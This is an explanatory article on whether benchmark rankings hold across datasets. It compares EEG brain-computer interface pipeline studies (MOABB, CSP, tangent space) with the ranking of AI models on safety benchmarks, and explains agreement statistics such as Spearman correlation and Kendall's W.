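# Do benchmark rankings hold from one dataset to the next? Evidence from brain-computer interfaces and AI safety tests

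## How benchmarks rank decoding methods and AI models

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to rank methods or systems, and a ranking is much more useful if it also holds on other benchmarks. Rankings often do not hold across datasets in research on brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a device. In *MOABB*, Jayaram and Barachant (2018) ran the same decoding methods on twelve open datasets. They got very different results from one dataset to another and found that several published improvements did not hold up. People who test AI models for harmful behaviour also publish rankings, which buyers, regulators and developers may want to rely on. Whether those rankings change as much between datasets depends partly on how each field produces its rankings.

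### From an electrode to a ranking of pipelines

*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain-computer interface (BCI) in its most basic form as a system that decodes a user's mental state or intention and maps it to a device's action. The main intended users have intact cognition but have lost muscle control, for example through a stroke or a spinal cord injury. Most BCIs that need no surgery use electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is cheap and safe, but it is noisy because the signal has to cross the skull.

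In a motor-imagery task, the user imagines a movement without making it. Imagining a hand movement weakens two brain rhythms, mu (8 to 13 cycles per second) and beta (roughly 14 to 30), over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head. Left-hand imagery therefore lowers their power near electrode C4, on the right, and right-hand imagery lowers it near C3, on the left. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* reports an accuracy of around 77% for interfaces built on this pattern.

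*Review of the BCI Competition IV* (Tangermann et al., 2012) describes the steps of a trial in a well-known competition dataset. The subject sits in an armchair facing a black screen. At second 0, a cross appears and a short tone sounds. At second 2, an arrow appears for 1.25 seconds. If it points left, the subject imagines moving their left hand until the cross disappears at second 6. Meanwhile, 22 electrodes record the voltage on the scalp 250 times a second.

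Jayaram and Barachant included the left-hand and right-hand trials of this dataset among their twelve. A pipeline is the full chain of steps that turns the raw EEG into a predicted label, and one of their standard pipelines goes like this:

1. The software cuts out seconds 2 to 6, keeps only frequencies between 8 and 35 cycles per second, and thins the recording to 128 samples a second. That leaves 512 readings from each electrode.
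2. Common spatial patterns (CSP), a method for finding informative mixtures of electrodes, replaces the 22 signals with six weighted sums. The weights come from trials with known labels, and they make each sum fluctuate strongly during one kind of imagery and weakly during the other.
3. The pipeline takes the logarithm of each sum's variance, which is a measure of its power. The trial is now six numbers.
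4. A linear classifier, which also needs labelled trials for its fitting, combines the six numbers and outputs "left" or "right".

The arrow on the screen gives the correct answer. A simpler pipeline skips CSP and computes the log variance of each electrode's signal directly. The benchmark measures which of the two pipelines decodes better.

To score a pipeline, Jayaram and Barachant split the trials from a recording session into five parts, fitted the pipeline on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They scored each pipeline by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly drawn right-hand trial a higher "right-hand" value than a randomly drawn left-hand trial. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When a subject had several sessions, they averaged the session scores, so each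 pipeline had one score per subject.

Averaging over subjects then gives a ranking but hides some detail. The competition itself set a harder task on the same recordings (four kinds of imagery, with training on one day and testing on another) and scored entries by kappa, a measure of agreement with the true labels that is 0 at chance. The five teams that entered averaged 0.57, 0.52, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 over the nine subjects. The winner clearly deserved first place, but the runner-up did slightly better on two of the subjects. A list of ranks also doesn't show that second place was 0.21 ahead of third, while third was only 0.01 ahead of fourth, and fourth 0.01 ahead of fifth.

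### From a harmful request to a ranking of models

A safety benchmark measures how likely an AI model is to cause harm, while a capability benchmark measures how well it performs a task. The two can rank the same models in opposite orders. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI language models, GPT-5 and GPT-2. GPT-5 is far better by any descriptive standard, but a safety benchmark may rate it worse because, unlike GPT-2, it can help design a weapon.

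*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranks six models by how safely they respond to harmful requests, such as one for instructions to make a poison. The researchers send each request to each model once. A second language model, the judge, then classifies the answer, following written instructions in its prompt. A model's harmful rate is the share of its answers that the judge classifies as harmful, and the models are ranked from the lowest rate (safest) to the highest.

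A benchmark's scorer is the part that turns an answer into a score, and the judge is one kind. Other benchmarks match strings, such as the stock phrases of a refusal, or use a trained classifier, and the choice of scorer can change how models rank. In BCI work, the experimenter's cue determines the right answer, so researchers have no such choice to make about it.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. In the others, a rude reply and a usable recipe for a poison can count equally toward the average.

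Other benchmarks test agents, which are models that act through software tools, but their "safety" scores measure quite different things. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares three of these scores. The AgentHarm score is one minus the model's score on harmful tasks. The InjecAgent score is one minus the success rate of attacks on the agent. R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless action records that the model correctly labels harmless, so a model that labels everything harmless scores 1. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher means safer, but the same 18 models rank in a different order on each.

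Papers differ even in the direction of their rankings. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models by their overall unsafe rate and gives rank 1 to the least safe, so comparing its list with a safest-first list requires reversing one of them. When the evaluation conditions change, ranks move most among the seven models whose average rank lies between 5.9 and 10.5. Their ranks have standard deviations from 1.30 to 2.57, compared with at most 0.78 for the other six. Some of this movement is to be expected wherever scores are close, as with the competition entries at 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29, because a small change in score can then make neighbours swap places.

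### Level, order and trained-model transfer

"Results do not carry over from one dataset to another" can mean three things, and people often run them together.

The overall level of scores may change from one dataset to the next. Every pipeline will probably score higher on data from practised subjects than on data from beginners, and more cunning requests will raise the harmful rate of nearly every AI model. This makes it misleading to compare a score of 0.85 on one dataset with 0.75 on another, but the ranking stays the same if all the scores shift together.

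A rank reversal occurs when method or model A beats B on one dataset but loses to it on another. The choice between them then depends on which dataset someone looked at.

Finally, a classifier trained on one dataset may fail when applied to another without refitting. For a BCI, this is a severe test even when both datasets come from the same person. Chevallier, Carrara and colleagues (2024), in *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science*, note that between sessions the electrodes may sit in slightly different places, the equipment may have been recalibrated, and the subject may be drowsy or tired.

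Level and order do come apart in practice. For another dataset in the same competition, Tangermann and colleagues mixed artificial EEG recordings in with real ones and compared how the entries did on each. The errors were slightly higher on the artificial recordings, by about 0.02. The entrants' positions in the two rankings nonetheless correlated at 0.89. (The organisers had used a CSP baseline to set the strength of the artificial signals, and CSP was central to all five top entries, so this was a fairly friendly test of whether order holds.)

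In their 2018 study of pipelines' scores and rankings, Jayaram and Barachant fitted every pipeline afresh to each subject or session, so no pipeline was tested on one dataset with weights learned from another. A pipeline that won on one dataset and lost on another therefore showed a failure of method transfer, meaning that its advantage over its rivals did not carry over even with fresh training data. Chevallier and colleagues made the same choice in their larger study and put transfer learning outside its scope. They note that scores from within a single session are an upper bound on what a BCI would achieve in live use. A frozen classifier could therefore do much worse than these studies suggest, and their rankings don't show whether it would.

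### What corresponds to a pipeline?

There are two ways to carry the BCI finding over to AI safety, and they need different evidence.

One way to compare the two fields is to treat a pipeline as an AI model and a dataset as a safety benchmark. The relevant evidence is then a set of scores for the same models on several benchmarks, which is what most published work on disagreement between safety benchmarks provides. But the match with the BCI study is loose. Researchers refit a pipeline to each BCI dataset, whereas testers run a language model unchanged on every benchmark. Two pipelines may also differ in a single step, while language models differ in size, training data and safety training all at once, so it is hard to tell why two models swap ranks. And the BCI datasets all pose the same problem, telling two imagined movements apart, while one safety benchmark may test for bias and another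 for help with weapons.

On the other reading, a pipeline corresponds to a safety method, such as a classifier that flags harmful requests, a detector that looks for deception, or a training technique meant to make a model refuse more reliably. This is closer to what Jayaram and Barachant compared, since CSP also has to be fitted before use. Here the evidence has to come from experiments that fit several methods afresh on each of several datasets and keep the underlying AI model the same. If researchers train a detector on one dataset and only test it on others, they learn how well that trained detector transfers. A poor result would matter to anyone about to deploy the detector, but the same method might still outperform others after refitting.

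We can't infer how stable the ranking of methods is from how stable the ranking of models is, or the reverse. If one company's models were so much more cautious than everyone else's that they topped every safety benchmark, the ranking of models would look very stable, but two training methods could still each win on half the datasets. Conversely, one method might improve every model it is applied to, on every benchmark, while the ranking of the models changes from one benchmark to the next.

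### Measuring how well rankings agree

Spearman correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If n models have no ties and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose two benchmarks rank four models as follows.

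| Model | Rank on benchmark 1 | Rank on benchmark 2 | d² | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Both benchmarks rank A and B above C and D but order the models within each pair differently. With only four models, a correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence that the rankings are related. Five of the 24 possible orders match the first ranking at least this well, so a random order would do so about a fifth of the time.

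Some papers instead report Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here four of the six pairs agree and two disagree, so tau is 0.33. This is lower than the Spearman correlation for the same two rankings, so one paper's tau is not directly comparable with another's Spearman correlation.

Researchers often use Kendall's W to measure agreement among more than two rankings. *Species Associations* (Legendre, 2005) explains it through the sums of ranks in the last column of the table. These sums are spread as widely as possible when all the rankings agree, and are equal when the rankings cancel each other out. W is the actual spread divided by the largest possible spread. In the example, the sums are 3, 3, 7 and 7, with a mean of 5, and their squared deviations add up to 16. Two identical rankings would give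 sums of 2, 4, 6 and 8, with squared deviations adding up to 20, so W is 16/20 = 0.8.

The two measures are tied together. For m rankings of the same models,

mean pairwise Spearman correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

With m = 2 and W = 0.8, this formula gives back 0.6. W runs from 0 to 1. When rankings are unrelated, so that their mean correlation is 0, W is 1/m, which is 0.5 for two rankings, 0.25 for four and 0.1 for ten. A W of 0 means that the rankings oppose each other as much as m rankings can.

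*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, and a W of 0.10 corresponds to a mean Spearman correlation of −0.2. The benchmarks therefore disagreed slightly more than unrelated rankings usually do, rather than faintly agreeing. The paper's p-value of 0.94 is consistent with this, since random rankings would reach a W at least that high about 94% of the time.

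According to Legendre, W is suitable only when all the rankings are meant to estimate the same general property, as when a panel of judges rates the quality of wines. A low W among four wine judges suggests that some of them are poor judges, but among four safety benchmarks it could mean either that some are poor measures or that each is a good measure of a different property. W alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

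## The 2018 comparison of brain-decoding methods across twelve datasets

Before 2018, a lab with a new decoding method usually recorded its own data or reused one of a few well-known datasets, mostly from two public competitions. Labs rarely shared code, so comparing a method with its rivals meant reprogramming the rivals from their published descriptions. According to Jayaram and Barachant, most papers compared a new method only with earlier work from the same lab, or with an old standard that is easy to program, such as CSP. To address this, they introduced MOABB ("Mother of All BCI Benchmarks"), an open-source package that converts public EEG datasets to a common format, runs any pipeline on all of them in the same way and tests the differences statistically. They first used it to compare six pipelines on twelve datasets.

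### Twelve datasets, 275 subjects

All twelve datasets contain two-class motor imagery. (Several carry the name of the first author of the paper that published them.)

| Dataset | Imagined movements | Electrodes | Trials | Sessions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physionet | left/right hand | 64 | 40–60 | 1 | 109 |
| Cho 2017 | left/right hand | 64 | 200 | 1 | 49 |
| Shin 2017 | left/right hand | 25 | 60 | 3 | 29 |
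| BNCI 2014-002 | right hand/feet | 15 | 160 | 1 | 14 |
| BNCI 2015-001 | right hand/feet | 13 | 200 | 2–3 | 13 |
| BNCI 2015-004 | right hand/feet | 30 | 70–80 | 2 | 10 |
| Yi 2014 | left/right hand | 60 | 160 | 1 | 10 |
| Grosse-Wentrup 2009 | left/right hand | 128 | 300 | 1 | 10 |
| BNCI 2014-001 | left/right hand | 22 | 144 | 2 | 9 |
| BNCI 2014-004 | left/right hand | 3 | 120–160 | 5 | 9 |
| Alexandre | right hand/feet | 16 | 40 | 1 | 9 |
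| Zhou 2016 | left/right hand | 14 | 100 | 3 | 4 |

Physionet supplies 40% of the subjects and the three largest datasets together supply 68%, while the other nine have between 4 and 14 subjects each. The part of each trial that the pipelines receive also varies, from two seconds to ten, and four datasets require the pipelines to distinguish hand from feet instead of left from right. If two pipelines swap places between datasets, any of these differences could be the cause.

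For each subject, every pipeline decoded the same trials with the same five-fold splits. The score was the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which depends only on how a classifier ranks the trials. Jayaram and Barachant preferred it to accuracy because it is less sensitive to unequal numbers of trials in the two classes. ROC-AUC and accuracy can differ a lot. Suppose a classifier gives every right-hand trial a "right-hand" value above 0.8 and every left-hand trial a value between 0.6 and 0.7. Its ROC-AUC is a perfect 1, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it misclassifies every left-hand trial.

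### The six pipelines

The pipelines are easiest to compare through the covariance matrix of a trial, a square table with one row and one column per electrode. Its diagonal holds the variance of each electrode's signal, and the other entries measure how strongly each pair of signals varies together. The matrix has 253 distinct entries for 22 electrodes and 8,256 for 128.

**Channel log-variance** uses only the variances on the diagonal and passes their logarithms to a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates the two classes with the widest margin. It performs poorly when several electrodes share noise. Suppose electrode 2 picks up only background noise with a variance of 100, while electrode 1 picks up the same noise plus a brain signal whose variance is 4 during left-hand imagery and 1 during right-hand imagery. The variance at electrode 1 is then 104 or 101, values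 that are almost impossible to tell apart on a single trial, and the variance at electrode 2 is the same for both hands.

**Common spatial patterns (CSP)** can cancel the shared noise. Subtracting electrode 2 from electrode 1 leaves only the brain signal, with a variance of 4 or 1. To find such combinations, as Lotte and Guan (2011), in *Regularizing Common Spatial Patterns to Improve BCI Designs*, explain, CSP starts from the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ of the two classes and searches for the electrode weights w that make

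J(w) = (wᵀC₁w) / (wᵀC₂w)

as large or as small as possible. The numerator is the variance of the weighted sum in one class and the denominator is its variance in the other. In the example, the largest possible J is 4. The solutions are the eigenvectors of C₂⁻¹C₁, and each eigenvalue is the J of its filter. The six weighted sums described earlier come from the filters with the most extreme eigenvalues, and the linear classifier that follows them is linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

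With many electrodes and few trials, CSP can also find weights that separate the training trials by chance. Lotte and Guan describe it as highly sensitive to noise and prone to severe overfitting on small training sets. Regularisation favours simpler solutions, and two of the six pipelines are regularised forms of CSP.

**DLCSPauto** replaces each covariance matrix C with (1 − γ)C + γI before applying CSP, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and γ is between 0 and 1. A larger γ shrinks the estimated covariances between electrodes. A formula sets γ from the data, which is why the name ends in "auto".

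**Tikhonov-regularised CSP (TRCSP)** adds a penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights, to the denominator of J and leaves the matrices unchanged. Large weights lower J, so a filter is less likely to depend on one electrode with a burst of muscle noise. To penalise large weights for both classes, the pipeline solves the problem twice, swapping C₁ and C₂, and keeps three filters from each solution.

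**Filter-bank CSP (FBCSP)** addresses a different weakness: the most informative frequencies vary from person to person. The pipeline splits the range from 8 to 35 cycles per second into six bands, runs CSP in each band and keeps four filters per band. It then selects the ten of the resulting 24 features that have the highest mutual information with the labels, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about which movement the subject imagined. A linear SVM combines these ten features.

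**Tangent-space projection** uses the whole covariance matrix. As Chevallier and colleagues explain, covariance matrices form a curved space, and ordinary straight-line distances between them are misleading. Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, supplies a better distance:

distance(P₁, P₂) = √(sum of log²λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of P₁⁻¹P₂.

With a single electrode, the distance is the absolute logarithm of the ratio of two variances, so variances of 1 and 2 are as far apart as variances of 50 and 100. With several electrodes, the distance stays the same under any invertible remixing of their signals. In the two-electrode example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and the distance is log 4, the same as it would be without the noise. The pipeline therefore doesn't need to find the right subtraction first. Standard classifiers need a flat space, so the pipeline projects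 the matrices onto one that touches the curved space at a reference point, much as a map flattens part of the globe. It then passes the coordinates in the flat space (253 for 22 electrodes) to a linear SVM.

The pipelines differ in more than their feature-extraction methods. Log-variance, filter-bank CSP and tangent space all use an SVM tuned by cross-validation, while plain CSP uses LDA. Filter-bank CSP and tangent space also start from regularised covariance estimates, which plain CSP doesn't. When tangent space beats plain CSP, the projection may therefore explain only part of the improvement. The cleanest comparison is between plain and Tikhonov CSP, because both use six filters and LDA.

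### From subject scores to a pooled verdict

Jayaram and Barachant thought scores from separate datasets were too different to pool because hardware, location and number of trials varied. They compared each pair of pipelines within each dataset and then combined the p-values across datasets.

Within each dataset, the study made a paired comparison, using the difference between the scores of pipelines A and B for each subject. These differences are unlikely to follow a bell curve, because some people cannot control a BCI and every pipeline scores close to chance for them. For datasets with fewer than 20 subjects, the study therefore used a permutation test. If A and B are equally good, each difference is equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test flips the signs in many or all possible combinations and counts how often the result favours A as strongly as the real data do. For the three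 larger datasets, the study used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences.

A permutation test on very few subjects can't produce a very small p-value. Zhou 2016 has four subjects, which allow only 16 patterns of signs, so its p-value can't fall below 1/16, or 0.0625, even if all four subjects favour the same pipeline.

Stouffer's method then combines the datasets. It converts each one-sided p-value into a Z value, the matching point on a standard bell curve. A p-value of 0.05 in favour of A becomes Z = 1.645, and equally strong evidence for B becomes −1.645. The pooled value is

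Z = (sum of wᵢZᵢ) / √(sum of wᵢ²), where wᵢ = √Nᵢ

and Nᵢ is the number of subjects in dataset i. Geneticists combine studies with the same formula, for instance in *Computationally efficient meta-analysis of gene-based tests using summary statistics*.

Suppose a dataset with 109 subjects favours A with p = 0.01 (Z = 2.33), and a dataset with 9 subjects favours B with p = 0.05 (Z = −1.64 for A). The weights are √109 = 10.44 and √9 = 3. Before rounding the two Z values, the calculation gives

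Z = (10.44 × 2.326 − 3 × 1.645) / √118 = 1.78.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in favour of A. Someone who reads only the pooled result would conclude that A is better and would not learn that B won on one of the two datasets. The result also depends on which datasets happen to exist. If there were five such small datasets instead of one, the pooled Z would be about zero, even though the large dataset would still have more than twice as many subjects as the five small ones combined.

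Jayaram and Barachant also applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter significance threshold when the same data are used for several comparisons. The study compared each pipeline with five others, so a correction for five comparisons would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and the pooled result in the example would no longer be significant.

The comparison measured the size of an advantage by the standardised mean difference, the average difference between two pipelines relative to how much that difference varies. It pooled these values across datasets with the same square-root weights, so Physionet, with 40% of the subjects, has about 21% of the weight. A large standardised difference doesn't always mean a large gain in ROC-AUC. A pipeline that beats another by 0.01 for nearly every subject can have a bigger standardised advantage than one that gains 0.10 for some subjects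 and loses 0.05 for others.

### Where the order changed

In the pooled results, all five other pipelines beat channel log-variance, and tangent space performed best. The results for single datasets were less consistent.

CSP beat log-variance in the pooled analysis, but the opposite trend appeared on Grosse-Wentrup 2009 and BNCI 2015-004. Overfitting could explain this. Grosse-Wentrup 2009 has 128 electrodes, the most of any dataset in the study, and Lotte and Guan cite the paper that introduced the dataset when they warn that CSP overfits. BNCI 2015-004 has 30 electrodes but only 70 to 80 trials. The overfitting explanation is a guess, though, because the study didn't vary the number of electrodes or trials within a dataset.

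Tangent space normally beat CSP, but Jayaram and Barachant write that this was "not true for half of the sampled datasets". That could mean that CSP won on six datasets or only that tangent space showed no clear advantage on those six. In the more carefully worded abstract of the journal version, they say that even the best methods show no significant improvement on some datasets.

Filter-bank CSP is the most striking example of a method whose ranking changed between datasets. *Overlapping filter bank convolutional neural network for multisubject multicategory motor imagery* notes that it won on datasets 2a and 2b of BCI Competition IV. *Filter bank common spatial pattern algorithm on BCI competition IV* (Ang, Chin and colleagues, 2012) presents the method on those two datasets, which MOABB lists as BNCI 2014-001 and BNCI 2014-004. Jayaram and Barachant also found that filter-bank CSP beat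 plain CSP on both. However, plain CSP beat it on others, including Physionet, and the pooled trend favoured plain CSP.

The original result therefore held up on the original recordings, even though the new pipeline was not an exact copy of the competition version, which used nine bands from 4 to 40 cycles per second and a different classifier. The result did not generalize from those recordings to motor imagery as a whole. Those two datasets contain 18 subjects in total, and a method that becomes well known by winning on particular recordings will naturally look good on them.

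### The missing gains from regularisation

Lotte and Guan had tested ten regularised forms of CSP against the plain version on 17 subjects from three competition datasets. The best forms raised mean accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points and median accuracy by almost 10. Most of the improvement was in subjects who had done badly with plain CSP. TRCSP was the only form significantly better than plain CSP. Lotte and Guan recommended that BCI designers adopt regularisation.

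Jayaram and Barachant found no such advantage for TRCSP, which contradicts Lotte and Guan's result. They found none for DLCSPauto either, but this is consistent with Lotte and Guan's own experiment, where DLCSPauto was one of only two regularised forms that did not outperform plain CSP. Jayaram and Barachant acknowledge this when they report their results, yet their discussion lists both methods among the surprises.

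The two studies even share nine subjects, because Lotte and Guan also used the recordings that MOABB calls BNCI 2014-001. The regularised pipelines failed to follow the original trend on competition data too, so a change of subjects can't be the whole explanation. But the two studies treated those recordings differently:

| | Lotte and Guan | Jayaram and Barachant |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Fixed training set and separate test set | Five-fold cross-validation within each session |
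| Time after the cue | 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 0 to 4 seconds |
| Frequencies (cycles per second) | 8 to 30 | 8 to 35 |
| Score | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |

The first difference probably matters most. In the competition, the training and test trials came from different days, while Jayaram and Barachant trained and tested within one session. Within a session, the signal has little time to drift, and a filter that depends on a quirk of the day's recording can still do well. Jayaram and Barachant themselves say that regularisation is least useful in this setting and that their results do not justify dismissing it. They wanted to repeat the analysis across sessions but considered it infeasible with the multi-session datasets then available. Six of their twelve datasets had more than one session, with 74 subjects in total. They also mention the different score and data splits as possible reasons for the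 discrepancy, and they published their code so that others could check for programming errors.

Lotte and Guan had already seen a hint of the same problem when regularised CSP did worse than plain CSP on a few subjects. Cross-validation on the training data should have turned the regularisation off, or nearly off, wherever it was harmful. They suspected that cross-validation predicts later performance poorly because EEG changes over time. If so, ranking pipelines by cross-validation within a session may not be the best way to predict which will work in a later session.

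Other papers have reported gains from regularisation. *Spatial Filtering for Brain Computer Interfaces* (2018) confirmed on two motor-imagery datasets that regularising the covariance matrix can improve classification. *Common spatial pattern reformulated for regularizations* (2021) found that regularised forms beat other methods on three competition datasets, especially when the training set was small and had many dimensions. Lotte and Guan mention that in their earlier work DLCSPauto significantly beat plain CSP when they used little of the training data, but not when they used all of it. Regularisation seems to help when data are scarce or noisy, so a single average over twelve datasets could easily miss the benefit.

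### Could the reversals be chance?

Nine of the twelve datasets have 14 subjects or fewer, so their estimates are very uncertain. If the true advantage is small, the 95% interval around a standardised difference is roughly ±1 with 4 subjects, compared with ±0.2 with 109. Jayaram and Barachant warn against trusting even very strong effects in datasets as small as Zhou 2016.

If tangent space had the same true advantage over CSP on every dataset, with a standardised difference of 0.5, a dataset with ten subjects would show a significant gain only about 43% of the time. A lack of significant gains on half the datasets would therefore be unremarkable. It would be surprising if CSP had scored higher on half of them, because with the same true advantage, a ten-subject dataset would favour CSP only about 6% of the time.

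The case for a real reversal is stronger with filter-bank CSP, which did significantly better than plain CSP on at least one dataset and significantly worse on at least one other. Jayaram and Barachant conclude that this is probably not purely chance, but significant results in both directions aren't decisive on their own. If two pipelines were equally good on all twelve datasets, and each dataset were tested in both directions at the 5% level, both pipelines would still have at least one significant win about a fifth of the time. The study did not directly test whether the size of the advantage differs between datasets, which would have been the natural check.

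Even so, the reversal is probably not due to chance. Filter-bank CSP won on the two datasets where the competition results suggested it would, and the datasets where it lost include Physionet, by far the largest. The cause is unknown. Physionet has more electrodes than the two competition datasets, fewer trials per subject, shorter trials, and subjects who were beginners. Having fewer trials is a plausible cause, since filter-bank CSP has to fit filters in six bands and then choose among 24 features. Separating these explanations would require changing one factor at a time, for example by discarding trials from the competition datasets until they had as few per subject as Physionet.

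### Subjects, recordings and algorithms

Average scores varied widely between datasets for every pipeline, while a plot of all the scores showed no clear separation between pipelines. Scores were far higher on Zhou 2016, whose four subjects had practised beforehand, than on Physionet, whose subjects had not. Jayaram and Barachant concluded that differences in BCI performance at that time came mainly from the recording conditions and the people, not the algorithm.

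This claim is about the level of the scores. The evidence for it is good, although the study doesn't calculate how much of the variation comes from each source. The result also depends partly on which algorithms the study included. All six pipelines are linear classifiers that use signal power and covariance in the same frequency range, and none is a neural network. A wider choice of methods might have shown larger differences between algorithms.

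The choice of algorithm still matters. A clinician with one patient and one headset can't exchange them for the trained subjects of Zhou 2016, but can run a different pipeline on the same recording with very little effort. The 2018 results suggest that tangent space would be a sensible first choice for a single session, that plain CSP would also be worth trying, and that channel log-variance would be a poor first choice. Jayaram and Barachant hoped that a larger collection of datasets would eventually show which features of a recording favour which pipeline. Chevallier and colleagues later helped to provide such a collection.

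## What larger brain-decoding studies have found since

Six years after the first MOABB study, Chevallier and colleagues compared 30 pipelines on 36 datasets. Tangent-space methods led more consistently than in 2018, but the ranking of the methods below them still changed from one dataset to the next. Other researchers have since compared pipelines person by person and tested large pre-trained networks.

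### Thirty pipelines on 36 datasets

Fourteen of the datasets contain motor imagery. Another 15 use the P300, a brain response that occurs about 300 milliseconds after a rare stimulus the user is waiting for. In a P300 keyboard, groups of letters flash, and the response follows the flashes that include the letter the user wants to type. The last seven use steady-state visually evoked potentials (SSVEP). The user looks at one of several flickering targets, and activity in the brain's visual area oscillates at that target's frequency.

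The motor-imagery part is less of a new test because 12 of its 14 datasets were already in the 2018 study. The pipelines changed more. Thirteen are Riemannian, meaning they compare covariance matrices using the curved-space distance described earlier. Eleven, which the newer study calls "raw", use methods such as CSP or log-variance. The other six are neural networks, which learn their own filters, and the study ran these only on motor imagery. As in 2018, every pipeline was trained and tested within a single session.

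Chevallier and colleagues write that the Riemannian pipelines outperform the others consistently across all datasets. They are comparing group averages, and the group with the best average may not contain the best pipeline. A Riemannian pipeline has the top score in 23 of the 25 motor-imagery comparisons in the study's tables (ten of left against right hand, nine of right hand against feet, and six with all the imagined movements). The two exceptions are on Shin 2017 and Zhou 2016. On Shin 2017, with left-hand and right-hand imagery, the Riemannian pipelines average 0.68 and the raw ones 0.67, but the highest score is 0.72, from plain CSP with LDA. On Zhou 2016, a small neural network called ShallowConvNet comes first.

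Nearly all the strong Riemannian pipelines are tangent-space ones. The simplest Riemannian pipeline, minimum distance to mean, assigns a trial to the class whose average covariance matrix is nearest. It averages 0.69 on the left/right datasets, worse than channel log-variance, which averages 0.73 or 0.74 depending on the classifier.

Tangent space also did well outside motor imagery. On the P300 datasets, a tangent-space pipeline had the best score on 14 of 15 and missed first place on the other by about 0.001, but only five pipelines were compared, and four of them were Riemannian. On SSVEP, tangent space with logistic regression led on six of seven datasets, but the competition was suspiciously weak. One rival, canonical correlation analysis, compares the EEG with sine waves at the flicker frequencies, and it never scored more than four percentage points above chance. It was right 8% of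 the time with 12 targets and 2.5% with 40, which is what guessing would achieve. Chevallier and colleagues describe it as a prominent method that depends crucially on the choice of sine waves, so its low scores seem more likely to reflect a faulty setup than a useless method. The SSVEP results are therefore poor evidence that Riemannian methods beat a well-configured rival.

### The 2018 reversals, revisited

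The appendix of the 2024 study gives every pipeline's average score on every dataset, so readers can check whether the earlier reversals still appear. The table below shows the left/right scores (ROC-AUC) for the closest counterparts of four 2018 pipelines and for ShallowConvNet, the best of the neural networks. The highest score in each row is in bold.

| Dataset | Trials per class and session | Tangent space | CSP | Filter-bank CSP | Log-variance | ShallowConvNet |
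|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin 2017 | 10 | 0.685 | **0.723** | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.608 |
| Physionet | 23 | **0.682** | 0.658 | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.652 |
| Lee 2019 | 50 | **0.836** | 0.769 | 0.751 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| Zhou 2016 | 50 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.885 | **0.957** |
| BNCI 2014-001 | 72 | **0.865** | 0.823 | 0.844 | 0.759 | 0.862 |
| BNCI 2014-004 | 72 | 0.794 | 0.801 | **0.804** | 0.783 | 0.724 |
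| Yi 2014 | 79 | **0.837** | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.749 | 0.791 |
| Cho 2017 | 101 | **0.746** | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.655 | 0.738 |
| Grosse-Wentrup 2009 | 150 | **0.881** | 0.764 | 0.797 | 0.817 | 0.865 |
| Schirrmeister 2017 | 241 | **0.876** | 0.772 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.848 |

Tangent space beats CSP on eight of these ten datasets, and on all nine that compare right hand with feet. That looks much more consistent than in 2018, but the table gives plain averages with no significance test, while the 2018 count may have included only statistically significant differences.

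The larger study finds the same filter-bank reversal. Filter-bank CSP again beats plain CSP on the two competition datasets (BNCI 2014-001 and 2014-004) and loses on Physionet, by 0.07. It also wins on the two datasets with the most trials. The number of trials was one plausible explanation for the reversal in 2018, and these results give it some support. Filter-bank CSP loses on all four datasets with 50 or fewer trials per class, and all four of its wins come on datasets with at least 72. However, plain CSP also wins on Yi 2014 and Cho 2017, which have enough trials by this standard.

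Log-variance again beats CSP on Grosse-Wentrup 2009, and narrowly beats it on Schirrmeister 2017, the only other dataset here with 128 electrodes. It loses on the other eight. This pattern fits the suspicion that CSP overfits when there are very many electrodes. The results for regularisation roughly fit it too. Tikhonov-regularised CSP does better than plain CSP on all four datasets with 64 or more electrodes, but on only one of the six with fewer. The gains are at most 0.02, and plain CSP is very slightly ahead on average across all ten datasets.

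Chevallier and colleagues conclude that neural networks typically need more than 150 trials per class, although ShallowConvNet and two other well-tested designs already do reasonably well with 50. In the table, ShallowConvNet beats CSP on all three datasets with more than 100 trials per class and on two of the seven smaller ones. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers tuned the other pipelines' settings to each dataset but ran the networks with the settings from their original papers. They also didn't enlarge the training sets with artificial variations of the trials, which can improve results considerably. A well-tuned network might therefore do better.

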